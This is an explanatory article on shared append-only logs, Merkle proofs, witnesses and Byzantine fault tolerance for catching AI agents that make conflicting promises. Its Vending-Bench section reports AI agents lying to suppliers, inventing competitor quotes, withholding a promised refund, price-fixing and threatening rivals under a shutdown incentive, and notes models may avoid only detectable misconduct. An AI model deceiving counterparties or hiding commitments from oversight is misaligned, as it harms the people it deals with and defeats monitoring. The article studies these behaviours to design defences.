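# Shared append-only logs for detecting conflicting commitments by AI agents

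## Promises made to different parties, and what a shared log could reveal

A commitment log is a shared record of the promises that AI agents make to other parties. An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it do things such as send emails, place orders and sign contracts for a person or organisation. That person or organisation is the agent's principal and is responsible for what it does. The log is append-only, so participants can add entries and readers can detect whether any have been removed or changed. The log is used to detect when an agent promises the same thing to different parties who cannot see each other's agreements.

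Suppose an agent has 100 machines to rent out for one week, and it promises 60 to buyer B and 60 to buyer C. Each buyer has a signed contract that looks sound, and neither can see the other's. They discover the problem only when the week begins and the agent is 20 machines short, by which time both may have turned down other offers. The agent is the promisor in both contracts, and B and C are the promisees. The two promises conflict because the agent cannot keep both. If the contract with B had been recorded in a log that C could read, C could have seen before signing that the agent would owe a total of 120 machines.

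Such a log relies on two tools from cryptography. The first is a digital signature, a short piece of data that the agent computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that message, and the check fails if even one character has changed. This stops the agent from later denying that it signed its contract with B.

A hash is a fixed-length string, often 256 bits, that a public formula computes from data of any length. Designers choose the formula so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, which means a hash can identify its input. If every log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, rewriting an old entry breaks its link to the entries after it, and a reader who saved a later hash can detect the change.

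### How Bitcoin stops a coin being spent twice

The digital currency Bitcoin uses signatures and hashes to solve a similar problem. A coin is only data, so its owner can try to pay it to two people. Bitcoin's ledger deals with this by giving each coin a unique name. Every payment creates one or more coins, called outputs, and an output's name is the hash of the payment that created it plus a position number. To spend an output, its owner signs a new payment that includes its name.

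Now suppose the owner signs one payment of output X to a shop and another payment of the same output X to a friend. Both signatures are valid. But the computers that run the network gather payments into blocks, and each block contains the hash of the block before it, so the blocks put all payments into a single order. Once the chain includes the payment to the shop, each computer strikes X from its list of unspent outputs and rejects any later block that spends X again. (A very recent block can still lose its place to a rival block, which is why a careful shop waits for a few more before handing over the goods.)

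A computer can check for double spending without judgement by looking for the same coin in two payments, and the order of the blocks determines which payment counts. Bitcoins exist only in the ledger, so the ledger also controls them completely.

The conflict over the machines is much harder to detect. Neither contract says which machines the buyer will get, so no name appears twice. Finding the conflict requires adding up the quantities and comparing the total with 100. That figure may appear in neither contract, so it has to come from a signed statement by the agent or from an outside register. An agent could hide the conflict by falsely claiming to own 200 machines. Adding up quantities doesn't work for exclusive dealing, because "I will rent only to you" contains no quantity, yet it conflicts with every promise to rent to anyone else.

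The second payment of a coin is also invalid as soon as the first is settled, whereas two promises about a future week may stop conflicting before that week arrives, because the agent may hire 20 more machines from a competitor or C may cancel. An entry in Bitcoin's ledger transfers the coin itself, but a log entry only records the agent's promise to provide machines. The agent can therefore break its promise to B by not delivering, even if it has promised nothing to anyone else.

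### Equivocation, conflict, breach and false statements

"Double-dealing" covers several kinds of misconduct, and a log helps with some of them far more than with others.

| | With the machines | What it takes to show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Equivocation**: signing two different statements where the rules allow only one | The rules require the agent to number its promises. It gives B a promise numbered 17, and gives C a different promise that is also numbered 17 | The two signed statements and the numbering rule |
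| **Conflict**: promises by one promisor that cannot all be kept | Promise 17 gives B 60 machines, promise 18 gives C 60, and the agent has 100 | Both signed promises, the number of machines, and a rule for adding up |
| **Breach**: failure to keep a promise | The week begins and B receives 45 machines | The signed promise, and evidence of what arrived |
| **False statement about the present** | The agent tells C that all 100 machines are free, after promising 60 to B | The statement, and a record of the fact it misstates |

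Equivocation is the closest analogue to double payment. Each number, such as 17, is a slot that may hold only one valid statement, so two different statements signed for one slot prove equivocation. A judge can check them without knowing anything about machines. But an agent can also cheat without equivocating, by numbering its promises correctly while promising 120 machines, more than it can supply. A reader can detect this conflict from the log only by also knowing the agent's capacity and understanding what the contracts mean.

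A breach happens outside the log. B can enter a signed complaint that 45 machines arrived, and the agent can enter a signed reply that it delivered 60. The log would then contain both claims but nothing to show which is true.

A shared log can reveal some false statements about the present. If the agent signs "all 100 machines are free" on Tuesday, and the log holds Monday's promise to B, the two entries show that the statement is false, unless B has since released the agent from the promise. But if the agent tells C that a rival has offered twice the price, there may be no entry in any log to check the claim against.

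A log can reveal a conflict without stopping it. A monitor, a party that reads the entries and looks for conflicts, *detects* this one by adding 60 and 60. To *prove* it to people who do not trust the monitor, it must hand over the signed promises and evidence that the log contained them, which Merkle trees and outside witnesses can provide. *Preventing* the conflict depends on when the log is checked. If C checks it before signing, C can refuse the deal, but if a monitor reads it at the end of the month, C only finds out why it never received its machines. *Punishing* the conflict takes someone with power over the agent or its principal, such as a court or whoever holds a deposit.

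Bitcoin can rely on preventing double spending rather than punishing it. A person who signs two payments of the same coin usually loses nothing, because the second payment fails. A shared log of promises often won't stop an agent from signing a conflicting contract with a second buyer, but the buyers can prove the conflict afterwards.

### What AI agents have done in tests

Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a language model runs a vending-machine business, provides some evidence on how agents treat their counterparties. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, the agent in the current version manages stock, orders, prices and supplier negotiations for a simulated year, and has to cope with adversarial suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds. The score is the agent's money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs.

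In February 2026 Andon Labs published its results for Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of that report, gives an average balance of $8,017.59, above the previous record of $5,478.16. The agent's instruction was to "do whatever it takes to maximize your bank account balance". It told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. In fact it had ordered from competitors, and it placed only one more order there. The supplier cut its price by 40%.

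"I order only from you" is a false statement about the present, not quite the double promise of exclusivity that a commitment log should catch. Inc. quotes an email from the test with slightly different wording, "since I'd be ordering everything from you exclusively", which is closer to a promise about future orders. The agent would then break that promise by buying elsewhere afterwards. A double promise would require the agent to have given a second supplier the same assurance, and Claude World's account mentions only one. A shared log could still have helped if it had included purchase orders, because the supplier could have looked up the orders placed with its competitors.

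Other incidents from the same test would have been harder to catch. The agent pressed for lower prices by citing rival quotes of $0.50 to $0.80 per unit for chips, which Andon Labs says it had made up. A missing log entry would be evidence against a quote only if suppliers were required to log their quotes. The agent also promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired Snickers bar and then decided not to send it, which broke one promise but did not involve a second, conflicting one. In its end-of-year review, the agent listed avoided refunds among its successful strategies.

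Later models have not moved steadily in one direction. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that accompanies the model) describes a test of an earlier version in Vending-Bench Arena, where several agents compete. The instructions said that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down after a year. The model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to dictate its prices by threatening to cut off its supplies. Andon Labs did not get to test the final version.

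Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in May, reports finding none of the earlier models' deception, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with rivals and threatened a price war against agents that strayed from the agreed price. It also earned much less than earlier Opus models. Claude Fable 5 followed in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes it lying to a supplier about a competing distributor's lower quote. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

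The most recent of these results concerns Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 ranks it as the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. Both findings can be right, because the tests measure different things. Anthropic had conceded in the Mythos Preview card that its testing of long-running contests between agents was still limited.

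It is hard to say how much of this would carry over to real business. The instructions reward little besides profit, there were few runs, and the models often show that they know they are in a simulation. Also, none of the incidents above is a clear case of an agent promising the same thing to two parties. A direct test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could give an agent 100 machines to sell and two buyers in separate email threads, then count how often it promises more than 100 machines in total.

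Andon Labs found that when Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical move, it seemed to do so to avoid the consequences rather than on ethical grounds. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude but refused to commit insurance fraud, and Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on "how detectable a given behavior is likely to be". If so, a log that makes conflicting promises easy to spot could deter such models, but it would also give them a reason to keep a conflicting promise off the log.

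### What current proposals record

B could not discover the contract with C through anything it does inside its own organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the general problem that when agents deal with each other across organisational boundaries, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The report distinguishes settings where several organisations have agreed on common rules from open environments with no central authority. A marketplace of the first kind could require sellers to log their rental contracts, but nobody could impose that rule on the open internet.

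Several recent proposals would have agents keep tamper-evident records, but not of their promises to counterparties. *From Cloud-Native to Trust-Native* (Li, 2025) proposes TrustTrack, a protocol with layers for identity, policy and behaviour. Each agent has a verifiable identity, publishes a signed policy, and signs records of its actions as it takes them. Hashes of these records go on a shared ledger. Li calls the policies "commitments", but they are limits on how the agent may operate, such as which data it may use or how many requests it may make. An agent could log its contracts with B and C, each within its policy, and still owe 120 machines in total. If the operator wrote a ceiling of 100 machines into the policy, an auditor who added up the logged contracts would find the excess, but TrustTrack's layers do not include a step that compares promises in this way.

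*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) has a narrower scope. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, and it defines a format for signed records of an agent's messages, tool use and reasoning. Its seven goals include showing that a record matches the conversation that took place, detecting anomalies such as unauthorised tool use, and meeting record-keeping rules like those in the EU's AI Act. They do not include comparing what an agent promised to different parties.

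Both are designs, not running services, so they don't show whether some marketplace already makes the comparison privately. If the rental agent kept records in the format that Birkholz and colleagues propose, its files would contain the signed promises to B and C, each in a separate conversation. But each promise would be a sentence in an ordinary message, with no label marking it as a promise, and B and C would still have no right to see the files.

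## How a signed promise is logged and a conflict is proved

A program cannot reliably add up promises that sit in the middle of two email threads. The agent therefore has to sign a short record with fixed fields, either alongside an ordinary contract or in place of one. Its promises to B and C might look like this:

| Field | Promise to B | Promise to C |
|---|---|---|
| Promisor | The agent's public key | The same key |
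| Number | 17 | 18 |
| Promisee | B's public key | C's public key |
| Resource | rental-pool-1 | rental-pool-1 |
| Quantity | 60 machines | 60 machines |
| Interval | 8 March, 00:00 to 15 March, 00:00 | The same |
| Condition | None | None |
| Expiry (when the buyer's claim lapses) | 15 March, 00:00 | The same |

The signature has to cover every field. If it left out the promisee, anyone who got hold of the record could put in their own name and claim 60 machines. The fields also need a fixed order and format, because even an extra space would make the signature check fail.

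### From signature to log entry

Both parties have a copy of the signed record, so either can send it to the log. The log's operator checks the signature and format and returns a signed receipt. In the receipt, the operator states when it accepted the record and promises to add it to the log within a fixed time. If the entry is still missing after that time, B can publish the receipt as evidence against the operator.

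The receipt also gives the promise a date that the agent did not choose. Without it, an agent that wanted to favour C could backdate C's contract. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) addresses a similar problem in Sello, a protocol in which the services an agent calls sign and log receipts of what it did. Someone who steals a service's key could backdate receipts to before the theft, so Sello uses the log's time to decide whether the key was still valid.

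At regular intervals the operator builds a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes, from the log's entries. The bottom row contains the hash of each entry. The operator hashes these in pairs to get the row above, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. It then signs the root together with the number of entries and the time. The result, called a signed tree head, is a few dozen bytes plus a signature, yet it fixes the content and order of every entry in the log.

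### Checking one entry in a four-leaf tree

Suppose the log has four entries, numbered from 0. The promise to B is entry 1, the promise to C is entry 3, and the other two belong to other agents. Write H for the hash formula and ‖ for joining strings end to end. The tree then has three rows:

- The bottom row is L0, L1, L2 and L3, where L1 = H(0 ‖ entry 1) and so on.
- The middle row is P = H(1 ‖ L0 ‖ L1) and Q = H(1 ‖ L2 ‖ L3).
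- The root is R = H(1 ‖ P ‖ Q).

The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry.

B has the promise and the signed root R. To prove that the promise is in the log, the operator sends B an inclusion proof, which consists of two hashes, L0 and Q. B computes L1 from its own copy of the promise, combines L0 with L1 to get P, combines P with Q, and compares the result with R. If the operator had logged 50 machines instead of 60, L1 would be different, and so would P and R. To fool B, the operator would have to find two inputs with the same hash.

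The proof needs one hash for each row below the root, or about log2(n) hashes for a log of n entries. That is 2 hashes for four entries, 20 for a million and 30 for a billion. At 32 bytes per hash, a proof in a log of a million entries takes 640 bytes. With a simple chain of hashes, B would have to follow every link from its entry to the newest one, which could take hundreds of thousands of steps.

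A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown. Suppose four more entries arrive. They form their own tree with root S, and the new root for all eight entries is H(1 ‖ R ‖ S). B saved R earlier, so the operator only has to send S. If B combines R with S and the result matches the new signed root, the first four entries are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Other sizes take a few more hashes, but never more than log2(n), rounded up, plus one.

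### What Certificate Transparency provides and leaves out

This machinery comes from Certificate Transparency, which Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) described in *Certificate Transparency*, a document also known as RFC 6962. It deals with certificates, the signed files that tell a browser which key belongs to a website. A certification authority that issues a false certificate for a bank lets an impostor pose as the bank, and the bank may never see the certificate because the impostor shows it only to victims. Public logs let the bank look for certificates that it did not request. (Browsers push authorities to use the logs by refusing unlogged certificates.)

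The logs work at a very large scale. Let's Encrypt, a certification authority that also runs logs, issues more certificates in a day than existed in 2013, according to Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. The older logs had annual cloud costs approaching seven figures, mainly because they kept their entries in large databases. A log of rental contracts would be much smaller.

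*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, is the current specification for certificate logs. It notes that the same mechanism could log any kind of data, given some criterion for what may enter. Domain owners have to detect false certificates themselves by reading the logs.

Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* explains that who can judge an entry varies from log to log. Only a domain's owner knows whether it asked for a certificate. The log for the Go programming language is easier to check, because each version of a software module may have only one hash, and anyone can search the log for a version with two. The same kind of check would catch an agent that signed two different promises with the same number.

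It would not catch promises 17 and 18. The promise to C is valid on its own, and C has no private knowledge that would make it look suspicious. Someone has to index the promises by promisor and resource, find the ones that overlap in time and apply a rule that decides whether they conflict. Certificate Transparency has no such rule. Chrome's monitor, which Acer (2025) describes in *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*, checks whether log operators keep their logs available and consistent and include the certificates they accepted.

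The monitor for a commitment log also has to download every entry. An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but an empty search result doesn't prove that no matching entry exists. If C asks the operator for this agent's other promises and gets an empty list, the operator may have left out B's. As an alternative to downloading everything, Transparency.dev suggests a verifiable map, a second tree in which each search term has a fixed position, so the operator can prove that the position is empty. Someone still has to check that the map agrees with the log.

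### The rule for the machines

For machines, the capacity rule is that at every moment, the promises in force must not add up to more than the promisor's declared capacity. If promise *i* covers qᵢ machines and the capacity at time *t* is K(t), the rule is:

Σ qᵢ ≤ K(t), adding up all promises *i* in force at time *t*

In the week of 8 March the total is 60 + 60 = 120, which exceeds 100, so the promises conflict.

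The total has to be checked at every moment because promises for different times can use the same machines. Suppose the agent had promised 60 machines to B from Monday to Wednesday, 60 to C from Thursday to Saturday and 40 to a third buyer all week. These quantities add up to 160, but the agent never owes more than 100 at once. A monitor can check this by sorting all the start and end times, keeping a running total of the machines owed, and comparing it with the capacity whenever a promise begins or the capacity falls.

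For a promise marked as exclusive, the monitor instead looks for any promise of the same resource to someone else at an overlapping time.

Someone also has to vouch for the agent's capacity of 100. The agent can most simply sign and log a capacity statement before it promises anything, so that promises totalling 120 contradict its own figure. Since the agent could overstate its capacity, it is safer to get the figure from someone who knows it, such as the data centre that houses the machines. That figure could still be wrong. Brömme (2026) stresses in *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* that a signature shows which key signed a record but does not make the record true. C therefore has to decide before signing whose word on capacity it will accept.

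Brömme describes a similar need for an outside figure when measuring how completely an organisation records its agents' actions. The measure is the number of required events on record divided by the number expected. The expected number has to come from outside the record, because otherwise missing events would be left out of both numbers.

### What goes into a proof of conflict

A proof of conflict is a bundle that a stranger can check without trusting whoever sends it. It contains the two signed promises, their inclusion proofs and the rule. For the machines it also needs the capacity statement and a proof that this was in the log. The stranger then takes these steps:

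1. Check that the same agent's key signed both promises, and that an accepted party signed the capacity statement.
2. Check all three inclusion proofs against one signed tree head.
3. Confirm that the promises cover the same resource and overlap in time.
4. Add the quantities and compare the total with the capacity.

For a log of a million entries, the three inclusion proofs together take less than two kilobytes.

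The signatures alone show that the agent made both promises. The inclusion proofs show the order of the promises, which matters if the earlier buyer has the better claim, and they show that C could have found the promise to B. The operator should publish the rule before anyone signs. Otherwise the agent could argue afterwards about whether two half-days count as a day.

The bundle cannot rule out a later entry that removed the conflict, such as a release by C or a new capacity statement. It makes sense to let the accused agent respond with any such entry and its inclusion proof, since it has a strong incentive to do so. If the log has a verifiable map, the accuser could instead prove that no such entry exists.

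### Split views and witnesses

These checks work only if B and C are looking at the same log. A dishonest operator could show B a tree that contains promise 17 and show C a tree that doesn't. B would get a valid inclusion proof, C would see a log that had only grown, and neither would notice the difference. Laurie and colleagues concede that such a split view defeats their checks, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

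If B and C compared tree heads, they would find two different roots signed for the same number of entries. The tree size is a slot, so the two signatures would prove that the operator equivocated. If the trees differed in size, the operator could not produce a consistency proof between them. But B and C don't know about each other, which was the original problem.

Witnesses make the comparison for them. A witness stores the last tree head it signed and, as Transparency.dev describes, countersigns a new one only after checking the consistency proof between the two. Once it has signed a tree that contains promise 17, it will not sign a later tree that omits that promise. C accepts only tree heads that enough witnesses have signed. Unlike a monitor, a witness doesn't need to read or interpret the promises.

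Slides on the website of the cryptology association IACR describe a policy of requiring signatures from M out of N witnesses. Suppose C requires two out of three. If one witness is dishonest, it can sign both trees, while the operator shows one tree to the second witness and the other tree to the third. Each tree then has two signatures. Requiring three out of four would defeat this attack, because each tree would need two different honest witnesses and there are only three.

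Witness networks are still new. In April 2026, Transparency.dev listed witnesses running at the staging level, but its production witness was still in preparation.

### The Agent Record

One project already runs logs of this kind for AI agents. *The Agent Record* (Maintainer, 2026) is an August 2026 Internet-Draft credited only to the "Maintainer" of the 1F916 Protocol Project. It reports a registry in production for a community of more than 600 agents. Each agent has its own append-only log of events, such as key changes, hashes of its stored memory and signed claims about other agents. The registry signs a tree head, which the draft calls a checkpoint, every five minutes. Witnesses check it equally often and publish their countersignatures somewhere the registry cannot write.

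Anyone who receives an agent's record can check it offline with a program called a verifier, which must return one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When the verifier returns it |
|---|---|
| **Witnessed** | All proofs hold, and a witness whose key the user already had has confirmed that the log grew from an earlier state |
| **Consistent-unwitnessed** | All proofs hold under a registry key that the user supplied, but there is no such confirmation |
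| **Unanchored** | All proofs hold, but every key came with the record itself |
| **Diverged** | A proof fails, a key doesn't match, a witness refused the checkpoint, or a witness saw a different one |

Maintainer's first version lacked the "unanchored" verdict. Without it, someone could frame the rental agent by generating new keys, signing two conflicting promises, building a small log around them and sending the whole package with the matching public keys. Every signature would be valid, although the real agent had signed nothing. Two outside reviewers audited the verifier within a day, and each found a different place where it took a key from the record it was checking. The project then found the same mistake in its own instructions for running the program.

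It also found a bug in the proof checks. The checks repeatedly halve the tree size, and the program did this with an operation that, in some programming languages, keeps only the last 32 bits of a number. A tree size of 2³² + 1 therefore became 1, the loop stopped too early, and forged inclusion and consistency proofs passed. An attacker needed only a record that listed this tree size, not a log with four billion entries.

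Review also led to three rules about witnesses. First, a witness's first countersignature on a log must not count towards a "witnessed" verdict, because the witness has no earlier version to compare the log with. Otherwise a registry could rewrite a log and get it a "witnessed" verdict by renaming it. Second, if a witness refuses a checkpoint, the verifier must treat the refusal as evidence against the checkpoint. Refusals had looked much like countersignatures, so a program could count a refusal as support. Third, a witness must not check the registry's signature with a key that the registry sent in the same reply.

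The maintainer deserves credit for publishing these defects, which show how much depends on the software. The verifier accepted forgeries even though the mathematics of Merkle trees was sound. The project's target is for two outsiders to build verifiers from the text alone and get identical verdicts on a fixed set of test records. As of the August draft, nobody outside the project had built one.

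The draft also has no fields for resources, quantities or intervals, and no rule for finding conflicts. An agent could log its promise to B as a signed claim, but a monitor would have to interpret the wording. An advantage of the separate logs is that C would only need to download this agent's log, not those of every seller in the marketplace.

### AGTP-LOG

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) instead has the platform that issued an agent's identity write the log entries. AGTP is a proposed protocol for communication between agents, and AGTP-LOG records when a platform creates, suspends, reinstates, deprecates or revokes an agent's identity. The platform also runs the log, signs every entry and accepts no outside submissions. Hood argues that this prevents an agent from forging or omitting parts of its own record.

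That is reasonable for identities but would not work for promises. B could not submit its contract, and an entry about it would record only the platform's claim that the agent promised 60 machines, without the agent's signature to prove it. The arrangement also gives the platform more power to cheat. Hood acknowledges that a compromised operator could refuse valid entries, backdate them or run two parallel logs, and leaves the detailed rules for witnesses and monitors to a later version.

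The draft also seems to contain a circular requirement. An agent's identifier is the hash of its founding document, which must include a receipt from the log. But the operator can issue that receipt only after logging an entry that already contains the identifier, so the platform would need the hash before it had finished the document.

Both drafts are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can make. The task force has not endorsed either draft, and neither is a standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them. This version of AGTP-LOG expired on 27 November 2026, and the current Agent Record draft expires in February 2027.

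### The gap between signing and publication

Other buyers cannot see a promise until the operator publishes it. The older certificate logs return a receipt at once and have a set time, by convention 24 hours, to add the entry. The operator may also show readers a tree head that is up to 24 hours old, so Laurie and colleagues put the longest possible gap at 48 hours, twice the permitted delay. That assumes the operator keeps to the limit, but Aas reports that important logs have repeatedly missed it.

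Newer certificate logs send a receipt only after the submission is in the tree. Chrome's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* allows these logs a declared delay of at most one minute. In other recent transparency logs, according to the engineer Filippo Valsorda, clients check inclusion proofs instead of relying on the operator's receipt. The Agent Record is a little slower, since an entry may wait five minutes for a checkpoint and up to five more for a witness.

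An agent can sign a second contract in seconds. Suppose it signs with buyer B at 9:00 and buyer C at 9:01, but the log doesn't publish either promise until 9:05. Both buyers checked the log before signing and found nothing. Faster publication makes this less likely but cannot rule it out, because B and C could check at the same instant and then both sign.

The solution is to log the promise before closing the deal. The agent signs its promise to C and sends it to the log. Before paying or turning down other offers, C waits for an inclusion proof under a witnessed tree head and reads every earlier entry. B does the same. Because the log puts the two promises in a single order, whoever holds the later one will see the earlier one. If B's promise is entry 1 and C's is entry 3, C sees that 60 of the 100 machines are taken and declines the deal.

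Certificate authorities already do something similar. They can log a "precertificate" before issuing the real certificate, and Laurie and colleagues treat it as a binding statement of intent, so an authority is responsible for a false precertificate even if it never issues the certificate. C would need slightly different terms, because it has to be able to decline a logged promise. Its refusal should also go into the log, because otherwise the 60 machines would still appear to be taken.

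Logging first adds a delay. A minute's wait hardly matters for a week's rental and might even discourage agents from rushing to commit first, but it would rule out deals that must close within a second. The operator could instead run the capacity rule on every submission and reject promise 18. Buyers would then have to trust the operator to apply the rule correctly and to have the right capacity figure. Hardware that never signs the same number twice would not help here, because the two promises have different numbers.

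Auditing afterwards is easier, because nobody has to wait and one monitor can check the log for all the buyers. Whether it catches a conflict early enough depends mostly on how far ahead people book. If the agent signs both contracts on 1 March and a monitor reads the log that night, B and C have almost a week to find other machines. The same audit would come too late for a rental that starts an hour after signing.

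## Preventing contradictory messages in distributed systems

Witnesses can expose a log operator that signs two versions of its log, but they cannot stop it from signing them. Designers of replicated databases go further and try to ensure that a machine either gains nothing by sending contradictory messages or cannot send them at all.

Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on n machines so that it can carry on when some of them fail. The copies stay identical only if every machine carries out the same requests in the same order, which one machine, the leader, proposes. In the Byzantine setting, up to f of the n machines may behave arbitrarily. They may crash, send nonsense or do whatever an attacker wants. (The name comes from a puzzle about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.)

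### One faulty leader among four machines

Suppose four machines keep copies of the payment records for an account that holds $100. The leader, L, is faulty, and the other three, R1, R2 and R3, are correct. The account's owner has requested two payments of $100, one to a landlord and one to a garage. L sends R1 a message listing the landlord's payment as request 1, but sends R2 and R3 a message listing the garage's payment as request 1. If each machine acts on L's message at once, R1 pays the landlord, R2 and R3 pay the garage, and their records no longer agree.

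The usual remedy is a vote. The machines send each other what they received, and each acts only when three of the four, counting L, vote for the same payment as request 1. L can vote for both payments, but a correct machine votes for only one. The landlord's payment therefore gets two votes and the garage's gets three, so only the garage's passes. Both payments can never pass, because any two groups of three machines out of four share at least two members, and since at most one of those is faulty, a correct machine would have to vote for both.

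*Efficient Byzantine Fault Tolerance using Trusted Execution Environment* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates why three machines are not enough to guarantee agreement when one of them may be faulty. A faulty leader A sends one proposal to B and another to C, and votes for both. B and C each see two votes out of three and act on different proposals. They can't require a third vote, because messages in an asynchronous network may take arbitrarily long, and a machine that has heard nothing can't tell whether the sender has crashed or the message is late.

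The same reasoning gives the general bound. A machine can wait for at most n − f votes, since f machines may never reply. Any two groups of n − f machines share at least n − 2f members, and at least one of these must be correct. So n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which means n ≥ 3f + 1. If machines could fail only by crashing, 2f + 1 machines would be enough. Jaffe, Moscibroda and Sen (2012), in *On the Price of Equivocation in Byzantine Agreement*, attribute the difference to equivocation. If every message went over a broadcast channel that reached all machines, n > 2f would be enough.

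### Trusted logs, trusted counters and echoes

*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes a system in which each machine has a small trusted module, called A2M, that holds numbered logs. The machine can add a value to a log, but the module has no command for replacing one. When another machine asks about entry 1, the module signs a statement containing the log's name, the entry number, the value, a hash of the log up to that point and a random number chosen by the machine that asked. The machine that asked checks the signature, the entry number and that the random number is its own, which rules out an old answer. A machine can therefore log only one of two conflicting payments as entry 1.

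This works only if nobody can tamper with the module. A bank that mainly fears malware can install the modules itself, but Chun and colleagues note that if a machine's owner might cheat, someone else, such as the hardware manufacturer, has to set up the module. With A2M, their replicated service tolerated f faulty machines out of 2f + 1. A network file system built on it had about 4% overhead compared with the same system on PBFT, a standard protocol that needs 3f + 1 machines to tolerate f faulty ones.

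TrInc, which Levin and colleagues proposed in 2009, reduces the trusted module to a counter and a signing key. *Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) describes how it works. A machine submits a message and a new number to its module. If the number is higher than any the module has used, the module signs the message together with the new number and the previous one. Otherwise it returns nothing. The receiver checks that the signature came from the sender's module and uses the previous number to tell whether a message is missing. The receiver has to trust the module to keep its key secret and never reuse a number.

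Broadcast protocols can prevent contradictory messages without special hardware by having the receivers compare what they got. In a protocol that Gabriel Bracha published in the 1980s, each machine forwards, or "echoes", the first message it gets from the leader. The protocol requires more than two thirds of the machines to be correct, so a group of four can tolerate one faulty machine. In such a group, a machine that receives three matching echoes tells the others it is ready to accept the message. It also does this after receiving two matching "ready" messages, because at least one of them must come from a correct machine. It accepts the message once it has three matching "ready" messages. Machines must be able to tell who sent each message they receive, but they don't need signatures that a third machine could check.

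### Why signatures must be transferable

The designers of A2M and TrInc said their systems needed fewer machines because of non-equivocation, the guarantee that a machine cannot get two different messages accepted under the same number. In 2012, Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* that non-equivocation is not enough without transferable signatures, which ensure that if B can verify that A sent a message, C can verify it too when B passes it on.

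| What the system provides | Machines needed to tolerate f faulty ones |
|---|---|
| Neither | 3f + 1 |
| Non-equivocation only | 3f + 1 |
| Transferable signatures only | 3f + 1 |
| Both | 2f + 1 |

Signatures alone fail because a faulty leader can sign both proposals and send them to different machines. Non-equivocation alone also fails. Suppose A is correct and broadcasts "pay the landlord", but the network delays its messages to C. B is faulty and behaves towards C exactly as if A had broadcast "pay the garage". B sends only one version of its messages, so it does not equivocate. C cannot wait for A indefinitely, and it cannot rule out that A crashed after B had accepted the garage payment, in which case C would have to accept it too. C therefore accepts the garage payment while A accepts the landlord's.

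If A had signed its broadcast, B could not have produced A's signature on "pay the garage". Digital signatures are transferable, meaning that a recipient can use them to prove to others who sent a message. Message authentication codes require less computation but are not transferable, because they rely on a secret key shared by sender and receiver. C does not have the key that A shares with B, and B could have computed the code itself. If the rental agent authenticated its promise to B only with such a code, B could not prove to C or a court that the agent had made it.

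With both properties, Clement and colleagues can convert any protocol that survives f crashes into one that survives f Byzantine faults with the same number of machines. In the converted protocol, each message carries a number that the sender can use only once and the signed history of everything the sender has received and sent. The receiver reruns the sender's program on this history to check that the message follows from it. Clement and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion is too inefficient to use as it stands.

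Machines can also agree on a bad decision. Ben-David and Nayak point out that these tools do not help if the machines must choose a value that a correct machine proposed. Meeting this requirement in an asynchronous network still takes more than 3f machines.

### How long prevention takes

*uBFT* (Aguilera, Murat and colleagues, 2022) measured the delay in a replication system with 2f + 1 machines. Normally, the receivers tell each other which message they have locked in for a given sequence number, and accept it once all of them match. If that stalls, the sender signs the message, and each receiver copies a record of it into its own region of shared memory, which all receivers can read but only that receiver can write. Each receiver then reads the other regions and rejects the message if it finds a different one signed for the same sequence number. The system assumes that the memory can crash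 but cannot return false data.

With one sender and two receivers, the fast method took 2.2 to 11 microseconds, depending on message size, and the slow method took about 86, mostly because of the signatures. Aguilera and colleagues estimated that a trusted counter on Intel's SGX, which runs programs in a protected part of the processor, would take at least 16 microseconds. They made this estimate on a different computer because their test machines lacked SGX. A complete replicated request took as little as 10 microseconds. Delays this small matter to a financial exchange, but a buyer who already waits a minute for a log entry would not notice them.

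### The dispute over trusted hardware

Researchers disagree about whether trusted hardware delivers the promised saving in practice. *Dissecting BFT Consensus* (Gupta, Rahnama and colleagues, 2023) raises three objections to protocols with 2f + 1 machines, about missing replies, speed and rollback. *Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) replies to each.

A client of a replicated database trusts a result only after f + 1 matching replies, because up to f machines may be faulty and could send false ones. But f + 1 machines are also enough to commit a request, and f of those may stay silent, so the client might get only one reply. Bessani and colleagues accept that this is a real problem and propose that machines that have committed a request send the others proof. For batches of 500 requests, they calculate that this adds 2% more messages at f = 10 and 5% at f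 = 30. The increase in bandwidth can be much larger, up to 89% for small transactions at f = 30, although more compact signatures would reduce it.

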